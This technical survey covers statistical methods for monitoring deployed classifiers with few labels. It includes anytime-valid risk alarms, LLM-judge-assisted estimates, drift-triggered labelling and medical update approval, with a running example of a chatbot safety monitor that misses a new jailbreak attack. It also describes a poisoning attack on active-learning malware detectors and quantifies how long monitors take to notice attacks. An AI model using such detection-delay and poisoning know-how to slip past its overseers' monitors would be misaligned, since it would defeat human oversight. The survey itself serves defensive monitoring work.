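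The learner in the 2005 result decides whether to request each label by tossing a biased coin, and no other selection method can improve on its worst-case regret by more than a constant factor. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) also uses random requests in a related setting, and its bound contains the same term as the 2005 bound. Choosing samples more cleverly can help only if the cases are less adversarial than the worst case. In simulations with 50,000 cases and 225 experts, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) found that a learner that chose when to request labels used far fewer of them than one that saw every label, with only slightly more regret. A malware author who studies the detector may produce samples that are closer to the worst case.

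### Malware labels that arrive late or wrong

Most of these tests simulate the analysts. Chen and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. The programs' verdicts often change as their vendors learn about new malware, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that the verdicts settle after about a year. Chen and colleagues gave their detector the settled verdict in the month the app appeared. A real analyst would not have that verdict yet, so Chen and colleagues' results are probably somewhat optimistic.

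The tests also leave out apps that are hard to judge. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and harmless if none did, which excluded about 13% of the apps in their source. For the 2019–2021 collection, Chen and colleagues required more than 15 detections. Detectors are likely to be uncertain about the excluded apps too, so in practice active labelling would use part of its budget on apps that even analysts may disagree about.

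To see how much wrong labels matter, Amalapuram and colleagues flipped a share of the labels for new apps. These are SEED's scores when 5% of the early apps had labels:

| Labels flipped | Android 2012–2018 | Android 2019–2021 | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.779 |
| 20% | 0.683 | 0.808 | 0.771 |
| 40% | 0.359 | 0.558 | 0.717 |
| 40%, corrected after 11 months | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.786 |

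SEED keeps labelled apps in a memory and trains on them repeatedly, so a wrong label harms the detector more than once. The remedy in the last row is to keep new apps out of the memory until their labels have had time to settle, then retrain. Waiting one or three months gave similar scores, but only because the experiment supplied correct labels after any wait. If verdicts take a year to settle, the 11-month version is the relevant one, and a new malware family could spread for most of a year before the detector learned from it.

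Randomly flipped labels also do less harm than real labeling mistakes. Antivirus programs are most likely to miss new malware, so the wrong labels would cluster in the families the detector most needs to learn. An analyst who examines the app directly can avoid this error, which is a good reason to use the monthly labeling budget on recent apps and leave older ones to the antivirus programs.

Attackers can exploit correct labels as well. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could submit apps designed to have a high pseudo-loss, so that analysts label them correctly and the detector trains on them. Enough of these apps could slowly shift the detector's decision boundary until other malware gets through. Chen and colleagues know of no established defence. This attack is harder when samples are chosen at random, because an attacker can then raise the chance of selection only by submitting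 more apps.

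## Risk alarms from small random samples

A small random sample of labels contains few of the monitor's errors, so it can take a long time to show that the monitor has become worse.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposed an alarm rule that later methods build on. A model's risk is its average loss, where the loss might be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. The operator chooses a tolerance, and the alarm goes off only when labels show that the current risk exceeds the risk at release by more than that tolerance. Harmless changes in traffic can trigger a drift signal but not this alarm.

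### Counting labels in the chatbot example

The simplest estimate of how many labels this takes comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If an operator labels n random cases, then with probability 1 − δ the true risk is no lower than the observed average minus

**margin = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)**

At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 needs about 600 labels and a margin of 0.01 needs about 15,000.

In the earlier chatbot example, a new attack raised the share of harmful conversations among cleared traffic from 0.10% to 0.61%. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 58,000 labels for a margin as small as that half-point rise. The number is this large because the inequality has to hold for any risk, including 50%, where random samples vary most. Samples of rare events vary much less, so an exact calculation requires fewer labels.

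The chance that n random labels from cleared traffic include at least one miss is 1 − (1 − 0.0061)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 490 labels. With 50 labels a day and a label delay of 14 days, the operator has those labels about 24 days after the attack starts. If the example's figures describe one day's traffic, some 12,000 additional harmful conversations have passed the monitor by then. (If they describe a week, as they did originally, the number is about 1,700.)

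Even then, a single miss is weak evidence of an attack, because 490 labels would contain at least one miss 39% of the time without any attack. To tell the two rates apart, the operator could plan one test on about 1,275 labels and raise an alarm if they include four or more misses. It would detect the attack 95% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. Collecting the labels would take about 40 days, during which the attack would get some 20,000 conversations through.

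The planned test also assumes that the operator knows the old rate was 0.10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 labels with no misses.

### False alarms from repeated checks

Few operators would wait 40 days to run a single test. If they run an ordinary test on each new batch of labels, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a Python library, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in t such tests as 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, where α is the chance of a false alarm in one test. With α = 5% and a test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%.

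Pooling all the labels so far doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data streams with a known average and recomputed an ordinary 90% lower bound on that average as data arrived. At any one sample size, the bound was too high in about 10% of streams, as intended. But the share of streams in which it had been too high at least once soon exceeded 10%.

The traditional remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, test number i gets a share proportional to 1/i². If the total is 5%, the 52nd weekly test can have a false-alarm probability of at most about 0.001%. This limits false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect, because the scheme doesn't account for the tests sharing most of their data.

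### A bound that allows constant checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use an anytime-valid bound, which keeps its error guarantee however often the operator checks it. Their test has three steps:

1. Before release, use labelled cases to calculate an upper bound U on the risk at release.
2. After release, whenever labels arrive, calculate an anytime-valid lower bound L on the average risk since release.
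3. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If the risk has stayed within the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if U is too low or L is at some point too high. If each of these errors has at most a 2.5% chance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The operator can also replace U plus the tolerance with a fixed limit, which removes the need to estimate the risk at release.

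One way to construct the lower bound is to imagine a gambler who bets that the risk is above some limit τ. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each label multiplies it by

**1 + λ × (loss − τ)**

where λ is the size of the bet. If the risk is really τ or less, the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. The lower bound L is the lowest value of τ that such bets have not yet ruled out.

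Suppose the chatbot's operator tolerates a harmful share of 0.2% in cleared traffic and picks the best λ for the new attack, about 2.05. Each miss then multiplies the wealth by 3.04, and each harmless conversation multiplies it by 0.996. At the miss rate after the attack, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 1,110 labels, including about seven misses. In practice, the operator doesn't know the size of the attack beforehand, so the GLIDE guide averages the wealth over many values of λ. The guarantee still holds, but the alarm usually comes a little later than with the best λ.

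The choice of loss also matters. The attack raises the chatbot monitor's overall error rate only from 1.1% to 1.6%, so a test with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, as in some of Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments, would not raise an alarm. The operator needs to track the harmful share of cleared traffic instead, with a much smaller tolerance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their alarm on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently set off the alarm, although it looks like the mildest one to a person. They also simulated a different kind of sequential test, which looks for any departure from a stable stream. It responded much the same way to slow drift whether the drift was harmful or harmless.

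The guarantee still holds when labels arrive late, as long as they arrive in complete random batches. If harmful cases are labeled sooner than others, as in card fraud, the early labels are not a random sample and the alarm can be false. MAPIE, an open-source Python library, implements this kind of monitor, which needs at least some labels.

### The cost of a long quiet period

The lower bound L applies to the average risk since release, so a long quiet period delays the alarm. In the chatbot example, 1,000 labels from before the attack would typically reduce the gambler's wealth to about 0.05. Raising it to 20 would then take about 2,210 labels from after the attack, twice as many as from a fresh start.

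GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates a chatbot that sometimes makes things up. A language model judges 100 conversations a week, and people review 20 of them. The operator wants an alarm if the rate of made-up answers exceeds 30%. When the true rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, ordinary weekly confidence intervals raised four false alarms, while the anytime-valid monitor raised none.

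In a second run, the rate began to climb after week 15. The average since the start passed 30% in week 25, but the anytime-valid alarm came only in week 38, when the current rate was about 55%. It came this late even with a lenient setting that allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm. The ordinary intervals raised their first alarm in week 10, before anything had changed.

The operator can avoid this inertia by averaging over recent batches only, or by restarting the gambler with a wealth of 1 whenever the wealth falls below 1. Restarting weakens the guarantee against false alarms, because the gambler gets many chances to be lucky. With an alarm threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within m labels is at most m/A. To keep it below 5% over a year of 50 labels a day, A must be 365,000. Such a high threshold delays the alarm, because the wealth would need about 4,750 labels after the attack,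 or 95 days of reviewing, to reach it. The m/A bound tends to overstate the chance of a false alarm, especially if the normal rate is well below the limit.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also develops a betting test, but for the current risk rather than the average since release. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that another test that looks for the point of change has a shorter expected delay when the increase in risk is larger. Small but lasting increases therefore take the longest to detect.

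### Adding a cheap judge

A language model can judge thousands of cases for less than it costs people to review a few. Its verdicts are proxy labels and may be biased. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, introduced, uses a few ground-truth labels to remove the bias:

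**estimated risk = average proxy loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − proxy loss) on labelled cases**

Suppose a judge marks 1.5% of a chatbot's cleared conversations as harmful. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, the judge marks 16 and human reviewers mark 6, so the judge's rate is too high by 1 percentage point. Subtracting that from 1.5% gives a corrected estimate of 0.5%.

The correction makes the estimate unbiased even if the judge is bad, but doesn't guarantee that it will be precise. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply each proxy loss by a weight η, which sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. At η = 0, only the ground-truth labels count. When every loss is 0 or 1, the variance of the estimate is

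**[p(1 − p) + η²q(1 − q) − 2ηγ] ÷ n + η²q(1 − q) ÷ N**

Here p is the true risk, q is the average proxy loss, and γ is the covariance between the two losses. There are n labelled and N unlabelled cases. With many unlabelled cases and the best η, the variance is about 1 − ρ² times what it would be with labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between true and proxy loss. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the number of labels needed for a given precision by about half.

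That correlation is hard to achieve when harm is rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance at η = 1 in terms of the judge's error rates. The table applies both formulas to the chatbot after the attack, for a judge that catches 80% of the harmful conversations the monitor missed. The last two columns give the number of labels needed, relative to the number needed when using labels alone.

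| Judge's false-positive rate | Full reliance (η = 1) | Best η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 0.93 |

Relying fully on a judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless conversations as harmful nearly doubles the number of labels needed. As a rough rule for rare harms, full reliance helps only if the judge and the reviewers disagree less often than harmful conversations occur. Here they disagree on 1.1% of conversations, and only 0.61% are harmful. With the best η, the judge reduces the number of labels needed, but only by a quarter.

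The operator also has to estimate the best η. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses methods that estimate it from the same labels they use for the final result. These methods always do worse than labels alone if the judge's verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, and otherwise help only above a minimum number of labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from earlier batches, as an anytime-valid bound requires. Their method also adds and subtracts proxy losses, which widens the range of possible estimates and loosens the bound. The alarm comes sooner only if the reduction in variance outweighs the effect of this wider range.

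### How much sooner the alarm came

In experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. They allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a live system.

The first test ran an image classifier on increasingly noisy photographs. The average risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered alarm came at about step 760, and an alarm based on labels alone at about step 800. A method that used no labels from the live stream raised no alarm during the test. When the classifier's own confidence was used to assess its predictions, the alarm still came about 30 steps sooner than with labels alone.

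The second test monitored a small language model that answered questions from several benchmarks. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with labels alone and step 500 with the help of a judge. Better judges gave earlier alarms:

| Judge | Average alarm step, η fixed at 1 | Average alarm step, η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
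| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The weakest judge with a fixed η gave almost no gain over labels alone. With GPT-4.1 and an adjusted η, the alarm's delay after the risk passed the limit fell from 250 steps to 170. In a further test on images, an inaccurate judge gave no gain when η was adjusted and could delay the alarm when η was fixed.

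These savings are modest, and the errors were far more common than jailbreaks would be in most traffic. The method is attractive for a safety monitor mainly because a bad judge cannot push false alarms above the limit. If a new attack fools both the judge and the monitor, the ground-truth labels can still reveal it, but detection takes about as long as it would without the judge, or longer.

### Using drift signals to time label purchases

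Instead of adding proxy labels, an operator can use a drift signal to decide when to buy real ones. MLDemon, the method by Ginart and colleagues, does this in cycles:

1. Label a batch of consecutive cases (35 in their tests) and estimate the model's accuracy.
2. Compare this batch with the previous one, and update a straight line that predicts the change in accuracy from the change in the drift signal.
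3. Wait for a set period without buying labels.
4. At the end of the period, combine the age of the last labels with the line's prediction. If accuracy has probably stayed within the permitted error, wait for one more case and check again. Otherwise, start a new batch.

If the drift signal has been a poor predictor, the line's forecasts are too uncertain to extend the wait, and the method behaves like a fixed schedule.

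The number of labels required depends on how fast the traffic can change. Ginart and colleagues assume that the distribution of cases and labels changes by at most Δ from one case to the next. To keep the error in estimated accuracy below ε, an operator needs a batch of about 1/ε² labels, which stays current for about ε/Δ cases. The label rate is therefore about

**(1/ε²) ÷ (ε/Δ) = Δ/ε³**

Halving the permitted error takes eight times as many labels. If accuracy can fall by at most 1 percentage point per 10,000 cases (Δ = 0.000001), the operator has to label 0.8% of cases to estimate accuracy within 5 points, and every case to estimate it within 1 point. These figures leave out constant factors.

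Ginart and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no policy can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors, whatever drift signal it uses. When the signal predicts accuracy well and accuracy is stable, MLDemon can need as little as a quarter to a half as many labels as a fixed schedule. It can save more if the operator only wants to know whether accuracy is above a limit, because a rough estimate is enough when accuracy is far above it. But Ginart and colleagues show that if the operator sets MLDemon to rely almost completely on the signal, it might stop collecting labels altogether, which they call dangerous.

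In the tests, MLDemon's label savings depended on how reliable the signal was. In a stream of photographs in which more and more people wore masks, the signal detected the masks easily and MLDemon saved many labels. A policy that requested labels only after a drift alarm missed the slow early decline in accuracy and collected labels only near the end. On Australian weather forecasts, the signal was too unreliable to help, and MLDemon behaved like the fixed schedule.

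For the stricter of two accuracy targets, the fixed schedule labelled 1.3% of the photographs and more than 7% of the cases in the other two streams. The chatbot's 50 labels a day cover only 0.05% of its conversations. MLDemon also tracks overall accuracy, which the attack lowers by just half a percentage point.

### A limit on what unlabelled signals can save

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proved how much free inputs ("covariates") can help when labels are expensive. In this setting, the operator can use inputs to decide when to buy labels, but inputs can never justify an alarm.

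Suppose the risk rises from a safe level to r, above the limit τ. Let b be the share of cases the operator can afford to label while the traffic is safe. Once a rule suspects a change, it may label every case. A, as before, controls false alarms, with a probability of at most m/A within m cases. If the rule decides when to buy labels only from earlier labels, then its worst-case delay, in cases, is at least approximately

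**ln A ÷ h(r) + 1/b**

when A is large and b is small. The function h measures how much evidence an average label provides:

**h(r) = r × ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))**

Here h is the rate at which the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows with the best possible bet. In the chatbot example, h is 0.0027, and ln 20 ÷ 0.0027 gives the 1,110 labels calculated above.

The first term is the time needed to gather enough evidence, which remains even if the operator labels every case. The second is the wait for the next label. An operator who labels every hundredth case learns nothing between labels, so a change just after one label goes unnoticed for 99 cases. Cao proves that adapting the schedule to past labels cannot avoid a wait of this order in the worst case.

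If the harmful change also alters the inputs, a drift signal can trigger labelling during that wait. Cao proves that, for one simple type of input shift, such a rule achieves a delay of about ln A ÷ h(r). Using the inputs therefore saves at least 1/b cases compared with any rule that uses only past labels, though the rule still needs time to gather evidence. If only the correct verdicts change and the inputs stay the same, monitoring the inputs saves no cases, and the full bound applies to every rule.

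US census data show why the labels remain necessary. Cao trained a model on Californians to predict income and applied it to people elsewhere. The average inputs shifted by similar amounts in Washington, DC and South Dakota, but the model's error rate, 17.1% in California, fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

With a limit of 20.1% and A set to one million, the formula gives about 820 cases as the number needed to gather enough evidence in South Dakota. A monitor that labelled everyone took 878 cases on average to raise the alarm. With a label budget of 0.5%, a rule triggered by changes in the inputs took 1,225, and one that used only past labels took 6,800. The bound guarantees a difference of only about 1/0.005 = 200 cases between these two rules, so most of the gap reflects the particular past-label rule Cao tested. Nobody yet knows how close a better rule based on past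 labels could come to the bound.

The next table shows average delays on the income task, measured in cases. The first two columns of results cover three states where the model did worse. For the last three columns, Cao left the inputs unchanged and raised the error rate by flipping whether some predictions counted as correct. The combined rule splits its budget between input changes and past labels. Each run stopped after 200,000 cases, so the largest averages understate the true delay.

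| Label budget | New state, input trigger | New state, best rule using past labels | Flipped, input trigger | Flipped, past labels | Flipped, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,063–2,030 | 3.4–3.6 times as long | 136,060 | 4,906 | 9,614 |
| 0.5% | 1,131–2,118 | 5.7–5.9 times as long | 171,413 | 8,417 | 17,597 |
| 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 12.2–12.9 times as long | 193,622 | 18,957 | 41,934 |

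The input trigger was fast in the new states even with few labels. But it missed the higher error rate in 458 of 500 runs when the inputs stayed the same and the budget was 0.2%. The combined rule detected the change in all but four of those runs, but took about twice as long as the rule that used only past labels, because it had split its budget. In the new states, it was almost as fast as the input trigger.

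The input trigger requests many labels even when a change is harmless. In Washington, where the model had improved, the trigger requested labels for more than 99.7% of people because their inputs continued to differ from those of Californians. The budget of 1% or less applied only to Californian data. Cao reduced the rate to about 2% by having the monitor treat the new inputs as normal once labels had shown them to be safe, but tested this only on the income task.

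The chatbot has 100,000 conversations and 50 labels a day, so 1/b is about 2,000 conversations, or half an hour of traffic. That guaranteed saving is negligible next to the 22 days reviewers need to produce 1,110 labels. A drift signal would help much more if it let the operator call in extra reviewers at the right time. If the larger team sampled enough conversations for 1,110 labels in two days, the alarm could come about 16 days after the attack started instead of 36. Fourteen of those 16 days would be the label delay, which Cao's model does not include.

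## Medical AI and the evidence needed to allow an update

An operator whose monitor has become worse still needs evidence that a replacement would be better. Hospitals have the same problem with classifiers that read X-rays or predict infections. Like safety monitors, they flag a few dangerous cases among many harmless ones. In the United States, the makers of these classifiers also have to satisfy a regulator before making significant changes.

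### A pandemic that barely moved the accuracy score

A large change in the patients doesn't always call for a new classifier. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) followed a classifier that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays as COVID-19 reached a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They had 239,235 X-rays of 78,542 patients from 2016 to 2020. They tracked the classifier's average AUC across the conditions and compared it with drift tests that need no labels. For these tests, they applied maximum mean discrepancy to the images (compressed to 512 numbers each), to the classifier's 14 outputs, or to both together. For the COVID-19 comparison, they drew 500 X-rays from each of two 30-day periods with a 30-day gap between them.

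The AUC hardly changed during the first wave, but the combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. The drift may instead have done little harm, but the stable AUC is weak evidence for that. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so the AUC could not show whether the classifier would miss it. Averaging can also hide changes. When Kore and colleagues altered the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions were more sensitive. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote them.

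The drift tests needed large samples. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, the combined test detected the change when Kore and colleagues added 5% more patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected added patients over 65 only at 30% and added men only at 40%. With 500 X-rays in each sample, it did not detect added men even at 50%. A small clinic could need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

Kore and colleagues want a drift alarm to trigger a new evaluation, and they describe a case where this would matter even with a regular audit. Suppose a hospital reviews 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. If the classifier is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, the audit finds an error rate of 11%. If the mix then reverses, the true error rate rises to 19%, but the audit still finds 11%. A drift test on the patients' sex would show that the hospital should change the audit's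 sampling or weights, but not whether it should replace the classifier.

### How acceptable updates add up to a worse device

Suppose a hospital wants to replace its current AI device, and the manufacturer offers a series of updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show that the natural rule of accepting any update about as good as the current version can gradually ruin the device. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep, which occurs when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one.

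Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if neither the miss rate nor the false-positive rate rises by more than a set margin, and at least one of them falls. For example, with a margin of 5 percentage points, a manufacturer could release a series of updates that each make one rate 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which rate gets worse.

| Version | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
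|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% |
| Update 1 | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| Update 2 | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Update 8 | 15% | 15% |
| Update 16 | 20% | 20% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the previous one, but after 16 updates both error rates have doubled. This can happen without measurement error or cheating. A manufacturer might try to make the device cheaper or simpler, or might repeatedly overfit to its training data.

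Measurement errors make the problem worse because they accumulate over repeated tests, as false alarms do. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update, a manufacturer who proposes 20 such updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

### Policies that limit bad approvals

Feng and colleagues compare several approval policies. Two use an ordinary test with a 5% error rate, one comparing each update with the latest approved version and the other comparing it with the original. Comparing with the original prevents unlimited decline, but it also lets a device that has improved greatly fall back to about where it started.

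Their own policy requires an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It works as follows:

1. Set an allowance for bad approvals, such as an expected 0.2 within any window of 15 periods.
2. Give each proposed update a share of the allowance, which becomes the permitted error rate of its tests. With equal shares, this is about 1.3%.
3. Test the update against the approved versions in order, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure.
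4. Approve the update if it passes every test. It can wait a few periods for more labels if the evidence is not yet sufficient.
5. Return the share to the allowance once the update's tests have left the window.

The fixed order in step 3 requires fewer labels because the manufacturer can run every test at a 1.3% error rate instead of dividing that rate among the tests. A bad update is unacceptable compared with at least one approved version. To be approved, it would have to pass the test against the first such version by luck, which has at most a 1.3% chance of happening.

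A more generous variant restores some of the allowance whenever an update proves superior to the last version that earned this reward. Feng and colleagues don't reward approval alone, because a manufacturer could then earn more chances by alternating between two equally good versions.

They ran each simulation 50 times. In the first, the proposed updates slowly get worse, as in the example above. In the second, the updates improve for 15 periods and then alternate between 10 periods of decline and 10 of improvement. In the third, the manufacturer retrains the same model on a growing set of data.

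| Policy | Slow decline: final miss rate | Alternating: final miss rate | Growing data: average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 21.2% | 30.3% | 42.6% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 28.9% | 7.8% |
| Test against the original | 22.1% | 25.1% | 15.5% |
| Test against the latest version | 28.5% | 19.9% | 16.0% |
| Test against all versions, with an allowance | 22.2% | 20.1% | 17.5% |

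Only the last policy did well in both of the first two simulations. When the updates were good, this more cautious policy made the manufacturer wait for approvals, and the device missed 17.5% of cases on average, compared with 7.8% if every update had been approved immediately. By the end of that simulation, though, the miss rate had fallen to 4.8%, close to the 4.2% for approving everything.

These policies use far more labels than most operators have. In the slow-decline simulation, 200 labelled patients arrive in the first period and each later period brings ten more than the one before, for a total of about 239,000. A rough calculation shows why so many are useful. Suppose a new version is exactly as good at finding sick patients as the old one, but the two disagree about 10% of them. To have an 80% chance of showing that the miss rate has not risen by more than 5 points, the manufacturer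 needs about 250 sick patients if the test's false-approval rate is set at 5%, or 375 if it is set at 1.3%. If one patient in 20 is sick, the manufacturer needs to label about 5,000 or 7,500 random patients. A margin of 1 point instead of 5 takes 25 times as many.

The guarantee also assumes that the ranking of the versions is stable over time. Feng and colleagues broke this assumption by making the proposed versions better than the current one in some periods but worse on average. Their policy then ended with a miss rate of 37%, compared with 23% for never updating. Over the whole run, the average miss rates were 31% and 29%, respectively. This is discouraging because drift is a common reason for updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem with approval policies designed for data whose distribution changes.

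Feng and colleagues also admit that no automatic policy they tried could control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

### Letting a risk bound decide what is allowed

An operator also has to decide what to do while the evidence for an update is still coming in. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Drift2Act that chooses between adjustments that take few resources, retraining, returning to an old version and handing cases to people.

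The system first uses drift signals, such as changes in the embeddings and in the model's uncertainty, to estimate the probability of each of four situations: no drift, input drift, concept drift, and drift that affects only a subgroup. Lamaakal and colleagues trained it to distinguish them by simulating each one. In most of their simulations of concept drift, only the labels change, so the label-free signals can't detect the drift. The system has to rely on its one signal that uses late labels, which measures how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

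A table from further simulations gives the expected benefit of each action in each situation, where 1 means a 10-point reduction in the error rate. If the system assigns 80% probability to input drift and 20% to concept drift, adapting the model to unlabelled cases has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62, compared with 0.35 for buying labels. With the probabilities reversed, the expected benefit is 0.38 for adapting and 0.65 for buying labels. The system also subtracts each action's cost.

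A second component limits these choices. The system labels a small random sample of recent cases and calculates an anytime-valid upper bound on the error rate. If the bound is at most 20%, the system may carry on, recalibrate, adapt or request labels. If the bound is higher, the system hands cases to people and schedules a rollback to an earlier version, or retraining if a rollback isn't possible. It can roll back at most once in 400 steps and retrain at most once in 800.

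Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures in different styles such as photographs and sketches (DomainNet), and small images with artificial drift. Labels arrived 50 steps late. Each cell gives, in order, the number of violations (steps with an error rate above 20%), the number of steps until recovery, and the total cost in arbitrary units.

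| Method | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | Artificial drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 / 210 / 3.2 | 63 / 260 / 4.1 | 52 / 185 / 2.6 |
| Adapt all the time | 3 / 74 / 58.0 | 6 / 110 / 64.0 | 4 / 66 / 52.0 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 / 96 / 41.5 | 14 / 132 / 45.0 | 10 / 92 / 36.0 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 / 98 / 18.7 | 11 / 141 / 22.5 | 8 / 84 / 16.8 |
| Drift2Act | 0 / 62 / 24.6 | 1 / 88 / 29.8 | 0 / 58 / 21.2 |

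Adding the bound removed nearly all violations and raised the cost by about a third. In another test, the system still calculated the bound and obtained labels, but a high bound no longer forced it to hand cases over to people. Violations rose to six on Camelyon17 and nine on DomainNet, so the benefit came mostly from the forced handover. Some of this benefit is automatic, because an error rate measured only on the cases the model keeps tends to fall when people take the hard ones. The results don't include the share of cases that people had to handle.

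The figures also conflict with the paper's own definitions. Recovery time counts the steps until the error rate is back to 20% or less, and every step before that is a violation, so a method with no violations can't take 62 steps to recover. The bound is also too wide to be usable. The system requests at most 64 labels at a time, and with 64 labels the published formula adds a margin of 30 percentage points. Even if the model got all 64 cases right, the bound would exceed 20% and the system would hand over cases permanently. Getting the bound down to 20% would take about 170 labels if the model made no errors, or about 850 if it were wrong 10% of the time. The full method also divides its permitted error among time steps, which makes the margin even wider. Making risky actions depend on a bound is a sound idea, but these numbers are not good evidence of how well it works.

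A fixed limit only partly prevents bio-creep. Nobody approves the version each adaptation produces, and the system compares it with the 20% limit rather than with earlier versions. A model that starts with a 5% error rate could therefore rise to 20% without breaking the rule.

### What a bound on old labels guarantees

Lamaakal and colleagues state their guarantee for the current error rate. But when labels arrive 50 steps late, their algorithm has to sample from a window of 1,024 cases, the newest of which is 50 steps old, so the bound applies to the average error rate over those cases.

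If the error rate jumps from 5% to 45%, the window's average passes 20% only when 384 of its 1,024 cases come from after the jump, which happens 434 steps later. Until then, an operator who had labelled the whole window could correctly say that the average was within the limit, even though the model was getting 45% of its current cases wrong. With a small labelled sample, the wide margin of error would trigger the handover sooner, but only because the estimate was so uncertain.

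To apply the bound to the current error rate, the operator needs a drift allowance like the one Deng adds for fraud monitors. The cases in the window are about 560 steps old on average, so if the error rate can rise by at most 1 point per 100 steps, the current rate is at most about 6 points above the bound. A new attack can raise a safety monitor's error rate much faster than 1 point per 100 steps.

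Lamaakal and colleagues found that longer delays mostly slowed recovery. On Camelyon17, recovery took 54 steps with no delay, 62 with a delay of 50 steps, and 78 with a delay of 100. One violation also occurred at the 100-step delay. A larger label budget shortened recovery somewhat, from 86 steps with 1,000 labels to 55 with 5,000.

Old labels are more useful for comparing two versions than for measuring current risk, since the operator can run a new version on stored cases. But the new version must not have been trained on those cases. Drift2Act retrains on all the labels it has and can then reuse the same labels to calculate the bound. If it does, the retrained model would look better than it is, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

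### Alerts that change their own labels

Running a new version on stored cases also assumes that the old version did not affect the labels. This is reasonable for X-rays, because a tumour is there whether or not the software flags it, but less reasonable for software that predicts what will happen to a patient. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer, where the true outcome may be impossible to measure because the test result changes what patients and doctors do.

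Suppose that, without early treatment, 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A monitor flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and treatment prevents half of the 80 cases.

| | Without early treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 80 | 40 |
| Cleared patients who develop sepsis | 20 | 20 |
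| Precision | 80 / 200 = 40% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| Miss rate | 20 / 100 = 20% | 20 / 60 = 33% |

The monitor's recorded miss rate rises as treatment prevents more of the cases it flagged. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 patients who would become cases without treatment, and treatment prevents 90% of those 80 cases, the records show 8 flagged cases and 20 missed ones. The recorded miss rate is then 20 / 28 = 71%, although the monitor missed only 20 of the original 100. A monitor retrained on these records would rate patients like those 80 as fairly low risk, and might stop flagging the people who benefit most from an alert.

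Conversely, a false alarm may be recorded as correct, because a doctor who sees the alert may be more likely to diagnose sepsis in a doubtful case.

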